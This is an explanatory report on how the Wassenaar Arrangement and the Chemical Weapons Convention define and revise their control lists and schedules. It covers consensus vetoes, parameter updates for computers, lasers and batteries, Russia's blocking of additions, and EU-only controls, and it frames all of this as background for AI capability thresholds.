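# How the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Chemical Weapons Convention revise their technical lists, and what this offers AI capability thresholds

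## Control lists, chemical schedules and the bodies that keep them

International controls on technology mostly work through lists. Governments list the goods that worry them, by name or by some measurable property, and apply one rule to everything on the list, such as requiring exporters to get a licence or factories to report to inspectors. Companies and officials can then tell whether a particular machine or chemical is covered, which a general phrase like "dangerous technology" would leave unclear. But lists go out of date. Computers get faster until ordinary machines pass a limit meant for rare ones, and chemists make compounds that nobody had thought to list. Lists therefore need rules for changing them, which set who must agree to a change and how long they may take.

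Two regimes have written that second rule very differently. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on common export-control lists for arms and for dual-use items, which are goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty with 193 parties that bans chemical weapons. Its Annex on Chemicals contains three lists of chemicals, called Schedules.

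An international agreement on AI would face the same difficulty if it relied on thresholds. A compute threshold is a limit on the computing operations used to train an AI model. The US Commerce Department included one in its now-defunct AI Diffusion Rule, an export rule issued in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, describes that threshold as adjustable. A capability threshold is a limit defined by what a model can do, as shown by an evaluation. A model might cross one by guiding an untrained person through making a nerve agent.

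### Three ways of listing

The most exact entries on a control list set a numerical limit. The Wassenaar dual-use list has many of these, and states copy them into their own law. The version that the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department publishes, for example, covers software specially designed or modified for developing or producing digital computers with an "Adjusted Peak Performance" above 24 Weighted TeraFLOPS. A teraFLOPS is a trillion floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with a decimal point) per second, and the weighting depends on the type of processor. Adjusted Peak Performance is a control parameter, which is a measurable property whose limit value determines whether an item is on a control list. An engineer can calculate the figure for a given computer and compare it with the limit, which leaves little to argue about.

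Such an entry needs frequent updating. Six legal notices amended that line of the Hong Kong list between 2009 and 2025. The metric can become outdated as well as the limit. Until December 2005, the Wassenaar states measured computers by Composite Theoretical Performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second. They then agreed on the present formula, which the United States added to its regulations the following April through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

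Some entries control an item by naming what it is. *Wassenaar Arrangement Updates* (Griffiths, 2020), a set of slides for a Tokyo seminar by Philip Griffiths, then head of the Wassenaar Secretariat, includes sub-orbital vehicles, entry 9.A.4.h, among the additions of 2019. An entry based on a name does not lapse when this year's model outperforms last year's, but a new kind of product falls outside the existing names until somebody adds it. In practice, drafters mix the two methods. The Hong Kong line, for example, names a type of software and then uses a number to specify which computers count.

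The remaining method is to list a family of items by a feature that they share. Chemists can vary a molecule almost without end, so if a list named only single compounds, a maker could change one group of atoms and produce a compound that is not on it. A family entry describes a common molecular structure and the groups that may be attached at each position, so one entry can cover a great many compounds, including some that no one has ever made. After poisonings in the United Kingdom in 2018, states added families of chemicals to Schedule 1 of the Convention, a change that Kelle dates to June 2020 in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*. A family entry is harder to draft than a single name, because the drafters have to set a boundary among substances of which they may have tested only a few.

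### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement grew out of the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), through which 17 states (15 NATO members, Japan and Australia) restricted the sale of sensitive goods from 1950 to 1994. The historical targets were communist states, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Washington non-profit NTI. After the Cold War, the members agreed in The Hague on 16 November 1993 to wind up the committee. By the Wassenaar Arrangement's own account, states kept using the COCOM lists as the basis of their national controls after the committee ended on 31 March 1994, while working groups drew up new lists and rules for a successor.

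Russia, whose Soviet predecessor had been a target of COCOM's restrictions, joined the talks in September 1995 with the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. On 19 December 1995, in Wassenaar, a suburb of The Hague, 28 states agreed to establish the new body. Its first Plenary, in April 1996, could not agree on every point and broke off until July. By then there were 33 founding members, who adopted the founding document, the Initial Elements, and agreed to apply the new lists from 1 November 1996.

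Nine more states have joined since, and India became the 42nd member after the December 2017 Plenary. Members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Russia, Ukraine and every EU state except Cyprus. China is not a member, though NTI's profile mentions outreach to Beijing in 2008.

All 42 states sit in the Plenary, which makes the decisions. It normally meets once a year, in December, and its chair rotates annually. Its subordinate bodies are the Experts Group, whose national specialists deal with the lists, and the General Working Group, which deals with policy. Licensing and enforcement officers also meet yearly, and a small Secretariat in Vienna supports all of them. Deliberations are confidential, so outsiders see the lists and a short statement from the chair but not who argued for what.

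Every Plenary decision requires consensus, so any of the 42 participating states can block a decision by objecting. This makes the Plenary a veto point, a step at which one actor, or a set minority, can stop a change. NTI's profile lists "the absence of a veto" over list revisions among the differences from COCOM. That is hard to reconcile with the Arrangement's own rule, or with the profile's statement that members decide by consensus. The freedom NTI goes on to describe is real, but it concerns how a government applies the lists at home.

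The Wassenaar Arrangement has two control lists. The Munitions List had about 300 entries in 22 categories when Griffiths spoke in 2020, and its only selection criterion is whether someone specially designed or modified the item for military use. The Dual-Use List had over 1,000 entries in nine categories, from special materials and electronics to aerospace and propulsion. A laser or a computer looks the same in a car factory and in an arsenal, so its entries are defined by performance and other technical parameters, and it contains most of the numbers. The Dual-Use List has two annexes, a Sensitive List of 170 entries and a Very Sensitive List of 80. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists*, the current versions are those the Plenary agreed in December 2025.

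The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes the control lists of all the export-control regimes as politically rather than legally binding, and each state puts them into effect through its own legislation. The Initial Elements, reprinted in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2006), commit participating states to control every item on the lists but leave the decision on any particular transfer solely to each government. In a footnote to that commitment, France, Russia and Ukraine view "this list" as a reference list to help select dual-use goods. The Arrangement is not based on a treaty and has no formal means of enforcing compliance.

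National law therefore decides when a change reaches an exporter, and the date differs from country to country. South Korea, for example, adopted list updates from four export-control regimes at once when it amended its Public Notice on Trade of Strategic Items with effect from 1 September 2026. The regimes were Wassenaar and those covering nuclear goods, missiles, and chemical and biological items. A briefing by the law firm Yulchon, *Korea's Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026), puts the number of updates at about 80. Countries outside the Arrangement can also use its lists, which György Molnár, the present head of the Secretariat, told a conference on the Arms Trade Treaty are open to any interested country. His *General Debate Statement* (2026) also counted 45 partner countries with which the Arrangement holds regular outreach discussions.

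### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Convention is a treaty that binds its parties in international law. It entered into force in April 1997. Each party undertakes never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or retain chemical weapons, and to declare and destroy any that it has. Membership is close to universal. *CBW Kaleidoscope*, a magazine from the Indian defence institute IDSA, reported 184 member states in 2008. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Convention from The Hague, now reports 193, including China, Russia and the United States.

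The Convention's ban covers any toxic chemical, listed or not, unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, a rule known as the general-purpose criterion. The Schedules serve verification, because inspectors checking that parties comply need to know in advance which substances to look for. Schedule 1 covers the most poisonous agents known from chemical weapons programmes, whether or not they were ever used, and the key precursors from the last stage of making them. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with more civilian uses, and those in Schedule 3 may be produced in large commercial quantities. Kelle, a former OPCW official, points out that all three Schedules stayed as negotiated from April 1997 until June 2020.

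The OPCW has three main organs. The principal one is the Conference of the States Parties, in which every party has a seat. According to the OPCW, the Conference normally meets once a year, adopts the budget, elects the Executive Council, appoints the Director-General and oversees the other two organs. The 31st session was in November 2026, and TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* reported that its agenda included the election of 21 Council members.

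The Executive Council is the smaller body that meets between sessions of the Conference. Its 41 members serve two-year terms. Seats are allocated by region: nine each to Africa and Asia, five to Eastern Europe, seven to Latin America and the Caribbean, ten to the group of Western European and other states, and one that rotates between Asia and Latin America. According to the OPCW's *Executive Council* page, the Convention also requires the allocation to take into account the importance of a country's chemical industry and political and security interests. The Council holds three regular sessions a year and can call special meetings when needed.

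The Council's rules generally require a two-thirds majority on matters of substance. With 41 members, that means 28 votes, so 14 members can block a decision by withholding theirs, but no single state can. In practice, the Council has usually sought consensus anyway. Stopping a challenge inspection, which one party demands at short notice on another's territory, requires the votes of three-quarters of the Council.

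The Technical Secretariat, led by the Director-General, carries out the daily work of the Convention, including inspections. The Swiss diplomat Sabrina Dallafior became Director-General in July 2026. The Director-General can ask a Scientific Advisory Board for expert advice, and in 2018 requested a report on new types of nerve agent. The Board can recommend that states consider a change to the Schedules, but the states in the Council and the Conference decide whether to make it.

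### What a listing does

Under the Wassenaar system, listing an item usually means that exporters need a licence for it. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) describes Annex I to the Dual-Use Regulation, the EU's version of the lists, as identifying the goods, software and technology that require an export licence. Listed products remain legal to make and sell, and the national authority weighs each licence application by destination and likely use. Licensing also creates work for companies. Under South Korea's new rules, exporters must verify before applying who the purchaser, final recipient and end user are and what they intend to do with the goods. If the facts later appear to differ from the licence, the exporter must suspend the shipment and consult the authority.

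A listing can also oblige governments to inform one another. Every six months, participating states report their arms transfers to countries outside the Arrangement, as well as transfers and refusals of certain dual-use goods. One state's refusal to license a sale does not oblige the others to refuse. But for items on the Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists, a state that approves a sale essentially identical to one refused by another state in the past three years must notify the rest, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60.

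Chemicals on the Schedules are subject to oversight where they are made or kept, even if they never cross a border. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2021), parties must declare their stocks and locations of listed chemicals and precursors every year, and the OPCW monitors those declarations and verifies them on site. Export controls may also apply. The EU bases its own Annex I partly on the Convention's commitments, so a change to the Schedules can lead to a licence requirement in Europe.

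The regimes also differ in what happens when a government fails to apply a listing. The OPCW's Executive Council can take up a case of non-compliance and recommend measures to the Conference. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, the other members can raise the matter in Vienna, but the arrangement has no inspectors.

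## How the Wassenaar Arrangement changes a parameter

In December 2025, the Wassenaar states raised the general power limit for a common type of industrial laser from 1 kilowatt to 2 kilowatts. Once their governments apply the change, makers of lasers between the two limits no longer need a licence to export them. The change began as a national proposal, went through technical talks in Vienna and passed because none of the 42 states objected. Every proposal takes this route, but the talks are confidential, so outsiders cannot follow the laser proposal from meeting to meeting.

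### Drafting at home

Only a state can propose a change, though the idea often starts elsewhere. *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) describes how proposals usually begin. A licensing officer may notice that companies keep misreading an entry, or a defence ministry may find that the existing definitions don't cover a new technology. A company may complain that it needs a licence for something its foreign competitors sell freely. Requests to remove an item tend to come from companies and requests to add one from defence ministries, but most proposals modify an existing entry.

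Governments usually have standing contacts with their country's active industries. In the United States, the Commerce Department holds regular advisory meetings where companies, academics and non-governmental organisations can suggest changes to the list. In a field where the list rarely changes, an email or phone call to the right office may be enough to start a revision.

The government then fills in a form with thirteen sections, including the current text, the proposed text, the background, a technical justification and a date for review. In other sections, it explains how the item meets the Arrangement's selection criteria and which other entries would have to change as a result. The title often uses an everyday name for the item that does not appear on the list, because the list describes the item in technical terms.

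Governments usually justify widening a control by pointing to a security need, and narrowing one by arguing that the present text fails one of the selection criteria. The security case for a 2007 proposal on fibre lasers, for example, was that they were light, small and efficient enough for a portable weapon that could dazzle soldiers and would be hazardous to the naked eye at hundreds of metres or more.

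### The selection criteria

The Arrangement publishes these criteria alongside its lists. Griffiths sorted those for dual-use goods under two questions in his 2020 slides. One is whether the item matters enough, which means that it must be a major or key element of conventional military capabilities. The other is whether a control on it would be feasible, and this has four parts:

- foreign availability, meaning whether buyers can get the item from states outside the Arrangement;
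- objective specification, meaning whether drafters can describe the item clearly enough for different readers to reach the same answer;
- controllability, meaning whether authorities can in practice control its export;
- no duplication, meaning that no other export-control regime already covers it.

Under drafting guidelines that the states revised in 2007 and 2008, entries should also use control parameters that industry already knows and avoid "subjective" controls, which treat the same item differently according to its use.

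The control on rechargeable battery cells shows how the criteria work. Its limit on the energy a cell stores for its weight recently rose from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram. Weight matters in small drones and soldiers' radios, so cells above the limit can plausibly count as a major element of a military capability. The specification is objective because a laboratory can discharge a cell, measure the energy released and divide it by the cell's weight. The control is unlikely to duplicate those of the other regimes, which cover nuclear, missile, chemical and biological goods.

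The foreign availability criterion is harder to meet. China is a very large producer of lithium cells and is not a member, so a licence requirement for cells that Chinese companies also sell would mainly burden the members' own exporters. Exports of dense cells also become harder to control once companies ship them in bulk as ordinary commercial products. The states have not published their reasons for the change, but a higher limit eases both problems by confining the control to cells that fewer companies can make.

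Evans cautions against reading too much into the word "objective." Anyone can measure a cell's energy density, but no measurement shows that control should start at 500 watt-hours per kilogram rather than 450. Negotiators choose the figure, and they consider their own exporters as well as the security risk.

### A year of talks in Vienna

Sources agree that the Experts Group meets three times a year but differ on the months. *Updating the control lists*, a training script from the French technical cooperation agency Expertise France, places sessions with a formal vote in April and September and one without a formal vote in June. Evans likewise describes two formal sessions, in March or April and in September, and an informal one in June or July, although another passage of his report puts the first meeting in June. *The Wassenaar Arrangement Munitions List* (Fleuriot 2018), a presentation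 by the Secretariat's senior officer for the lists, says the experts reach agreement in October. Most likely, the experts take decisions at formal sessions in spring and early autumn, and the exact dates vary. The June session still includes an informal vote, which shows each government where the others stand.

Governments submit proposals by a deadline, which Fleuriot places in February. The Secretariat then compiles earlier changes to the same part of the list, with the reasons for them, so that delegations can see whether an idea has come up before. Governments may also circulate informal documents called "non-papers", for example to ask how others classify a product.

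Governments agree on some proposals quickly. For the rest, the experts form technical working groups, in which other governments may offer counter-proposals. Evans describes a poll of each state's position at the end of the first two-week session. Over the summer, delegations look for parameters and limit values that everyone can accept, both in the informal session and in bilateral talks. The working groups report back in the autumn.

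When Evans wrote, the United States, Britain and Russia typically sent ten or more delegates, while Latvia, Luxembourg and Malta rarely sent any. Latvia later chaired the group, in 2019 and 2020. A company's engineer may join a national delegation, usually only while the experts discuss the relevant item, but must represent the state rather than the employer.

A text passes only if every state present agrees to it without reservations, so a delegation that cannot accept the wording can hold it up by keeping its reservation in place. The sponsor may offer a different figure or an exemption to get the reservation withdrawn, or may withdraw the proposal, which the French script allows at any time. The experts can also carry an unresolved proposal over to the next year. According to Evans, an unwritten rule lets a proposal remain under discussion for three years, after which its sponsor must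 withdraw and reformulate it.

Experts often agree to a text subject to their government's approval. Delegates negotiate on instructions from their ministries, and a compromise reached during a session may go beyond those instructions. They can then ask for new ones through their embassy or mission in Vienna. If no answer arrives by the end of the session, the experts can still settle the wording, and the ministries have until the Plenary to accept or refuse it. Evans calls the group's result a "conditional agreement". Reopening the compromise at that stage would mean consulting everyone else again, so in practice a government can only approve or reject the text as it stands.

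The lists go to the Plenary in December, after the General Working Group has considered them. The Plenary lasts two days, and most attendees have taken no direct part in the technical talks. They either approve the experts' work or make a political statement explaining why they cannot. Evans describes settling political objections before that point as an unspoken aim of the Experts Group. The 2025 Plenary ended on 4 December, and the new lists appeared the next day, according to a newsletter from the University of Liège (2025). National governments then have to change their own rules, which takes longer.

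An entry stays on the list until all the states agree to remove it, unless it has a Validity Note. The note makes the entry lapse on a set date if the states do not renew it. They can attach one when they need to change a text at once but have not had time to study the consequences. Evans counted three active notes in 2012, including one on equipment for intercepting mobile communications.

### How many proposals succeed

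In the early 2010s, the experts handled about 60 proposals in an average year. Later reviews were larger, and the share that succeeded varied.

| Review year | National proposals | Papers considered | Share agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 104 | 269 | about 80% |
| 2019 | 102 | 288 | about 52% |

The 2017 figures come from Fleuriot, who counted 165 technical papers on top of the proposals and gave the share agreed for 90 topics. He also listed 81 proposals for 2018, which the experts were still discussing when he spoke in May of that year. The 2019 figures come from Griffiths. These figures imply that the experts agreed about 72 changes in 2017 and about 53 in 2019. The most recent count is lower. *UK Strategic Export Controls 2025*, the UK government's annual report to Parliament, records that 40 of the experts' recommendations reached consensus at the December 2025 Plenary. It does not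 give the number of proposals, so a success rate cannot be calculated, and a "recommendation" may not be the same unit as a "proposal". The European Commission (2025) described the 2024 changes across all the export-control regimes as restricted in number and attributed this to Russia's behaviour.

These totals count each change equally, whether a limit moves by a factor of two or a definition is reworded. In *The Export Control Amendment Regulations 2025* (2025), the UK government described one batch of Wassenaar changes to military goods as routine technical updates, consisting of deleted or replaced definitions and editorial amendments.

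### The limit on computer performance

Computers have given the list's drafters more trouble than most goods. COCOM tied its limit on computers to the perceived level of Soviet computing, but new kinds of machine kept falling outside its definition of a controlled computer, which it had to revise repeatedly in the 1980s. The committee eventually settled on Composite Theoretical Performance, which the Wassenaar states inherited and used until 2005.

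This measure gave a definite result for any machine, but the drafters had invented it for export control and no company used it for anything else. Manufacturers had to take new measurements as they built their computers just to find out whether they needed a licence. The entry met the requirement for an objective specification but not the guideline that industry should already know the parameter.

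Another problem was that a change in the 1990s took about two years to get from proposal to national law, and computer performance was likely to double in that time. Delegates therefore had to set the limit for machines that did not yet exist. Suppose they want it to match a typical fast computer on the day the rule takes effect. If they expect performance to double in two years, they set the limit at twice today's level. If it instead doubles every 18 months, the typical machine will reach about 2.5 times today's level, and the limit will be 21% too low and will cover ordinary products. If the doubling takes three years, the machine will reach only 1.6 times today's level, and the limit will be 26% too high.

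The new formula replaced the unit of measurement, but the entries still needed regular updates. Hong Kong has amended its line on computer software six times, an average of once every two and a half to three years.

A third difficulty, which updating the figure could not solve, was grid computing. It let people combine ordinary machines around the world into something as powerful as a supercomputer, so requiring a licence for one powerful machine no longer prevented anyone from obtaining that computing power. Evans concludes that by then readers could interpret the entry well enough, but what it described was no longer meaningful. The states kept a reduced control on single purchases of large sets of hardware and turned their attention to the software that connects computers and exploits their combined power. Under the published criteria, the entry had become objective but hard to justify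 as controllable.

### The entry on intrusion software

In December 2013, the states added controls on internet surveillance systems and on items related to "intrusion software", which is designed to get past the protective measures of a computer or network, for instance to extract data. The intrusion software controls covered the equipment and software used to create, deliver or command it, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. The new entries had no numerical threshold, so whether a product was controlled depended on its function.

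Security researchers perform many of the same functions. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and offer bug bounties to outsiders who find flaws in their products. Both activities involve writing code that defeats protections, and researchers often send such code across borders so that others can reproduce and repair a fault. Google and Facebook objected that the controls could hinder penetration testing, bug bounties and the sharing of threat information. Inside Cybersecurity's *Revisions to Wassenaar cyber export-control agreement gain industry support* reported the technology companies' complaint that the expansion had unintended consequences and could hold back improvements in security.

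The states corrected the text at the December 2017 Plenary, four years after adopting it. Among other changes, they exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. Industry welcomed the revisions but called for more. Changing the entry required the same consensus as adding it, so the correction had to wait until every state accepted the exemption.

The guideline against subjective controls helps to explain what went wrong. A spy and a tester may use identical code, and the difference is who runs it and with whose permission. An entry that describes only the code will cover both uses, while one that depends on the user's purpose breaks the guideline. When the states returned to the subject in 2019, they also added an entry to the Munitions List, where the test is military design. The entry covers software specially designed or modified for offensive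 cyber operations.

### The changes of December 2025

The EU dual-use list that took effect on 20 November 2026 raised several limits for industrial goods. National Law Review lists these relaxations among the changes that came from the export-control regimes, separately from those that EU states adopted on their own.

| Item | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Single-mode lasers, general limit | 1 kW | 2 kW |
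| Multimode lasers | 2 kW (1 kW for efficient models) | 3 kW |
| Rechargeable battery cells | 350 Wh/kg | 500 Wh/kg |
| Underwater vision and lighting systems | on the list | removed |

The laser limits apply to non-tunable models that emit a continuous beam at wavelengths between 975 and 1,150 nanometres. "Single-mode" refers to a beam with one simple profile, which focuses to a very small spot. A model with a spectral bandwidth below 40 gigahertz, meaning its light covers a very narrow range of frequencies, still needs a licence above 500 watts. A new entry sets a limit of 1.5 kilowatts for bandwidths between 40 and 100 gigahertz. The states loosened the limit for ordinary factory lasers but kept tighter limits on these narrow-band models, which would be more useful for a weapon. The reason is probably that engineers can combine several narrow-band beams into one much stronger beam.

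The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that the Plenary updated the entries for lasers, including those common in the automotive, shipbuilding and aerospace industries. It also says the Plenary removed underwater vision and light systems, along with certain temperature sensors, because they had no military significance.

The chair's statement does not mention battery cells, but the change to them was probably agreed at the same meeting. The EU's amendments reflect regime lists dated between September 2025 and April 2026, and the Wassenaar Plenary met only once in that period. Ordinary battery cells also fit the Wassenaar Arrangement much better than the nuclear, missile, or chemical and biological regimes.

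### Whether consensus favours looser limits

Raising a limit and lowering one both require consensus, but the selection criteria make it easier to argue for loosening a control than for tightening it. A government that wants to add an item has to show that it is militarily important, that other suppliers do not undercut the control, and that authorities can define and enforce it. A government that wants to remove the item can argue that it fails any one of these tests. Commercial interests also favor loosening. A higher limit may benefit exporters in several countries at once, while a new entry immediately imposes costs on the members that make the item.

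Even so, consensus did not prevent the states from tightening the lists in the 2010s. They removed some controls in those years. The 2017 Plenary, for example, deleted the entry for robots with three-dimensional image processing and a control on technology for numerical control units, according to International Trade Compliance Update (2018). But the states also extended one munitions entry to all diesel engines specially designed for submarines and another to all satellite navigation systems, according to Expertise France. In 2019 they added digital investigation tools and software for monitoring communications to the Dual-Use List. US figures suggest that the regimes as a group also added controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2023 Annual Report* counts 46 technologies that the agency had identified for control under a 2018 law on emerging and foundational technologies, and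 45 of those controls were multilateral.

SIPRI reports that the export control regimes still made incremental updates in 2025, but that a Russian veto blocked several proposed additions to the Wassenaar lists. The Plenary chair's statement for that year lists updated, clarified and removed entries, but mentions no new ones.

The Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological goods, also works by consensus but does not include Russia. The EU list of November 2026 contains two of the group's recent restrictions. One lowered the threshold for controlling machines that build DNA and RNA from chains longer than 1,500 bases to chains longer than 500. The other added a precursor for chemical weapons. Consensus therefore seems to favour relaxing a list when members disagree about whom the controls are meant to restrain, and much less so when they agree.

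A rising limit is also weak evidence that states have become more permissive, because a fixed limit covers a growing share of ordinary products when the technology improves every year. Had the battery limit stayed at 350 watt-hours per kilogram, the control would have become broader without any decision to broaden it, so raising the limit may only have restored its original reach. Leaving the common list unchanged has the opposite effect on new kinds of item, which stay uncontrolled by the list until all 42 states agree to add them.

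## Consensus as a veto, and the controls adopted around it

Several Wassenaar states have tried since 2022 to add quantum computers, advanced chips and chipmaking machines to the common list. Most of those proposals have stalled, mainly because of Russia, according to public accounts. Exporters in the EU, Britain and several other countries still need a licence for many of these goods because their governments wrote the controls into their own law.

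### A veto where nobody votes

Any member of the Wassenaar Arrangement can veto a change to the control lists on its own, without explaining its reasons publicly. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) points out that any member can also block a change to a regime's rules or membership. The other 41 states would therefore need Russia's consent to expel it.

States can use this veto in different ways. They routinely object to single entries in the Experts Group, and the sponsor can often satisfy the objector by changing the text.

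A state may instead block a whole class of entries, such as all those on quantum technology or every proposal that adds a control. Redrafting does not help, because the state objects to having the control at all, or to the governments proposing it.

A state that does not object to an entry may also withhold its consent to get something else, such as a chairmanship or relief from a sanction. The other members then have to decide whether to concede, knowing that doing so may invite another demand.

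All these cases look the same to outsiders because the entry never appears. To tell them apart, they would need to know whether new wording changed the objector's position, how widely the objections ranged, and whether consent followed a concession. The talks are confidential, so outsiders must mostly rely on what governments choose to disclose.

### The evidence on Russia

The earliest official statement was a forecast made in March 2023, when the Dutch government announced national controls on advanced chipmaking equipment and said it would propose them in Vienna. Its trade minister added that consensus was unlikely and that Russia might block the proposal. Brockmann and Héau cite that statement in *The multilateral export control regimes*, SIPRI's review of 2023, and also say that Russia reportedly blocked US proposals on certain quantum technologies. Their source for the quantum case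 is a public talk by Alan Estevez, then the US official in charge of export controls.

The European Commission was cautious at first. In its White Paper of January 2024, it wrote that Russia "is reported" to have blocked important controls on emerging technologies, citing Senate testimony by Kevin Wolf, a former US export-control official. The EU is not a member of the Arrangement, so the Commission had no seat at its meetings.

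The Commission's language later hardened. Export Compliance Daily's *EU pursuing new law to adopt Wassenaar controls vetoed by Russia* (2024) quotes Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, on controls "where formal adoption is blocked by Russia". By September 2025, the Commission was using the explanatory text of a legal act to blame Russia's behaviour. SIPRI's summary of 2025 likewise refers to a Russian veto without qualification.

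These accounts are not independent, because they come from governments that support Ukraine or from researchers who rely on those governments' statements. They agree on the main point, and none names another state as the chief obstacle. But the White Paper attributes the blockage to "certain members, in particular Russia", so other members may also be responsible. A government that dislikes an entry can stay silent when it knows that Russia will object, and so avoid a dispute with the entry's sponsor.

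The Wassenaar Arrangement itself reports no blockage. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) describes the lists as "updated and improved", and the chair repeated that sentence word for word a year later. The Commission had described the 2024 changes as few. Both descriptions can be true, since a chair who speaks for 42 states has good reason to report only what they agreed.

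Russia's account is harder to find. The closest to an official one is a speech about arms control and non-proliferation forums in general, which Sergey Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, gave in Moscow in April 2026. In *Is There a Future for Arms Control*, Ryabkov (2026) said that "individual states and their associations persist in aggressively promoting their priorities" without regard for others, and that their initiatives therefore fail to win consensus. He also complained that some governments use these forums to settle scores with states they dislike. On this view, a failed initiative is the fault of sponsors who ignored another member's security, not of the member that refused it.

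Sanctions partly support this argument in the Wassenaar case. Brockmann's *The multilateral export control regimes*, SIPRI's review of 2022, reports that after the invasion the United States, the EU and their partners based their restrictions on trade with Russia partly on the regimes' lists. In EU law the link is automatic, because the sanctions regulation defines the dual-use goods that nobody may sell to Russia by reference to Annex I, the EU's own version of the lists. A Russian delegate who accepts a new entry is in effect helping to lengthen the list of goods that the EU bans from sale to Russia.

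That would be a reason to refuse almost any addition, however well drafted. It would also explain why the states could agree to relax the laser and battery limits in December 2025 while several proposed additions failed. The public accounts describe refusals, but none shows that Russia has traded its consent for concessions.

### What passed all the same

Russia has not blocked every change. Member states submitted 105 proposals in 2022, about as many as before the pandemic. That December, nine months after the invasion, the Plenary updated the entries for high-performance computers and certain lasers. It also added entries for supersonic flight technology and for a type of electric motor that drives submarines.

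The same meeting removed the Validity Notes from the entries on sub-orbital craft, lawful interception technology and digital investigation tools. Russia could have let all three controls lapse by withholding its consent, but it agreed to make them permanent.

In 2023, the states added controls on equipment for producing certain electronic components. They also clarified entries on sonar, optical sensors, encryption and some rocket technologies. They could not agree on the main emerging technologies, despite several years of discussion.

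Russia has not kept its opponents from chairing the Arrangement's Plenary either. Italy chaired it in 2024, Japan in 2025 and South Korea in 2026, and all three restrict trade with Russia. Brockmann and Héau report that Russia did prevent agreement on future chairs and plenary statements in the regimes for missiles and nuclear goods, to which it also belongs, and that Brazil ended up chairing both for overlapping periods. The Wassenaar chair can report on a Plenary without every member approving the text, which removes one occasion for a dispute.

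The record fits a block on entries for emerging technologies better than a general refusal to cooperate. Russia may not account for the whole delay even in those entries. In his review of 2022, Brockmann wrote that proposals on quantum technology, 3D printing, communications interception and drone jamming would probably need more time "irrespective of the geopolitical situation". Entries for fast-changing technologies are hard to write because the text can soon become obsolete. This explanation became weaker as governments wrote controls on the same technologies into national law, since they evidently had usable wording.

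### National controls, 2022 to 2024

The United States acted first, restricting exports of advanced computing chips, related software and chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022 and tightening those rules a year later. Japan adopted controls on items for making semiconductors in May 2023. The Russian veto explains these measures only in part. Brockmann and Héau describe the American arrangements on chipmaking equipment as aimed at China, which would have remained a target whatever Russia did in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

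In Europe, national controls are more closely linked to the stalled talks. The White Paper notes that some national lists built on discussions in the regimes, and that some governments were considering their own controls because agreement there had become so difficult.

| Date | State | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2023 | Spain | Controls on quantum computing, 3D printing and other emerging technologies |
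| 23 June 2023 | Netherlands | Controls on chipmaking equipment |
| 28 June 2023 | Lithuania | Export ban on aircraft engines, machinery and electronic devices, among other goods |
| 10 November 2023 | Finland | Consultation on controls for integrated circuits, quantum computers and 3D printing equipment |

Unlike the other measures, Lithuania's was meant to deny equipment to states at war with Ukraine, and it identified the goods by customs codes instead of technical parameters.

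Britain, Canada and the United States added controls on quantum computers and chip technology in 2024, with largely matching parameters. The American rule waived the licence requirement for many exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls, which gave governments a reason to copy the text. By then, a group of states was building a common list without the Arrangement's approval.

EU law already had a way to connect such national lists. Under the Dual-Use Regulation of 2021, a member state can notify the Commission of its own list, and the Commission publishes a compilation. Any other member state may then require its exporters to get licences for the listed items. The first compilation appeared on 20 October 2023.

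In the White Paper, the Commission described several weaknesses in this arrangement. A state did not have to consult the others before adopting a list, and could not tell whether they had adopted it too. Most governments applied the published items through catch-all controls, which are national rules requiring a licence for an unlisted item because of its intended use or user. Under these rules, officials notify exporters individually, so companies in general cannot look up what applies to them, and officials may miss some sellers.

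National controls also allow forum shopping, because they apply when goods leave the EU but not when they move within it. The White Paper gives the example of a Spanish exporter who may not ship a product from Spain to a country outside the Union. The exporter can sell it to a customer in a member state that has no such control, and that customer can legally export it to that country. The restriction then burdens Spanish companies without keeping the product from its destination.

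The EU tried to improve coordination before it replaced this system. EU Reporter's *EU bolsters economic security with new recommendation on export controls* describes a voluntary scheme in which governments share draft national lists with one another and the Commission before adopting them. The scheme did not oblige governments to adopt each other's controls.

### The EU-only entries and their legal basis

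The Commission wanted to add the blocked items to Annex I, which binds all 27 member states, but it had no general power to do so. Article 17(1) of the Dual-Use Regulation lets it amend the list by delegated act, a measure that the Commission adopts itself under powers granted by Parliament and the Council. The amendment must be "in conformity with the relevant obligations and commitments" that the member states have accepted as members of the regimes or by ratifying a treaty. If only decisions of the Wassenaar Plenary counted as commitments, Russia's veto in Vienna would also keep the blocked items off the EU list.

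The White Paper offered two ways to add the items. Parliament and the Council could pass ordinary legislation, or the member states could confirm that they had accepted international commitments to control the items, which would let the Commission add them under its existing power. In May 2024, Dombrovskis welcomed a promise by EU ministers to work on the problem, and several trade groups asked the Commission for a solution.

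On 23 May 2025, the EU member states informed the European Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". On that basis, the Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) adds items that the Arrangement had not yet put on its own list.

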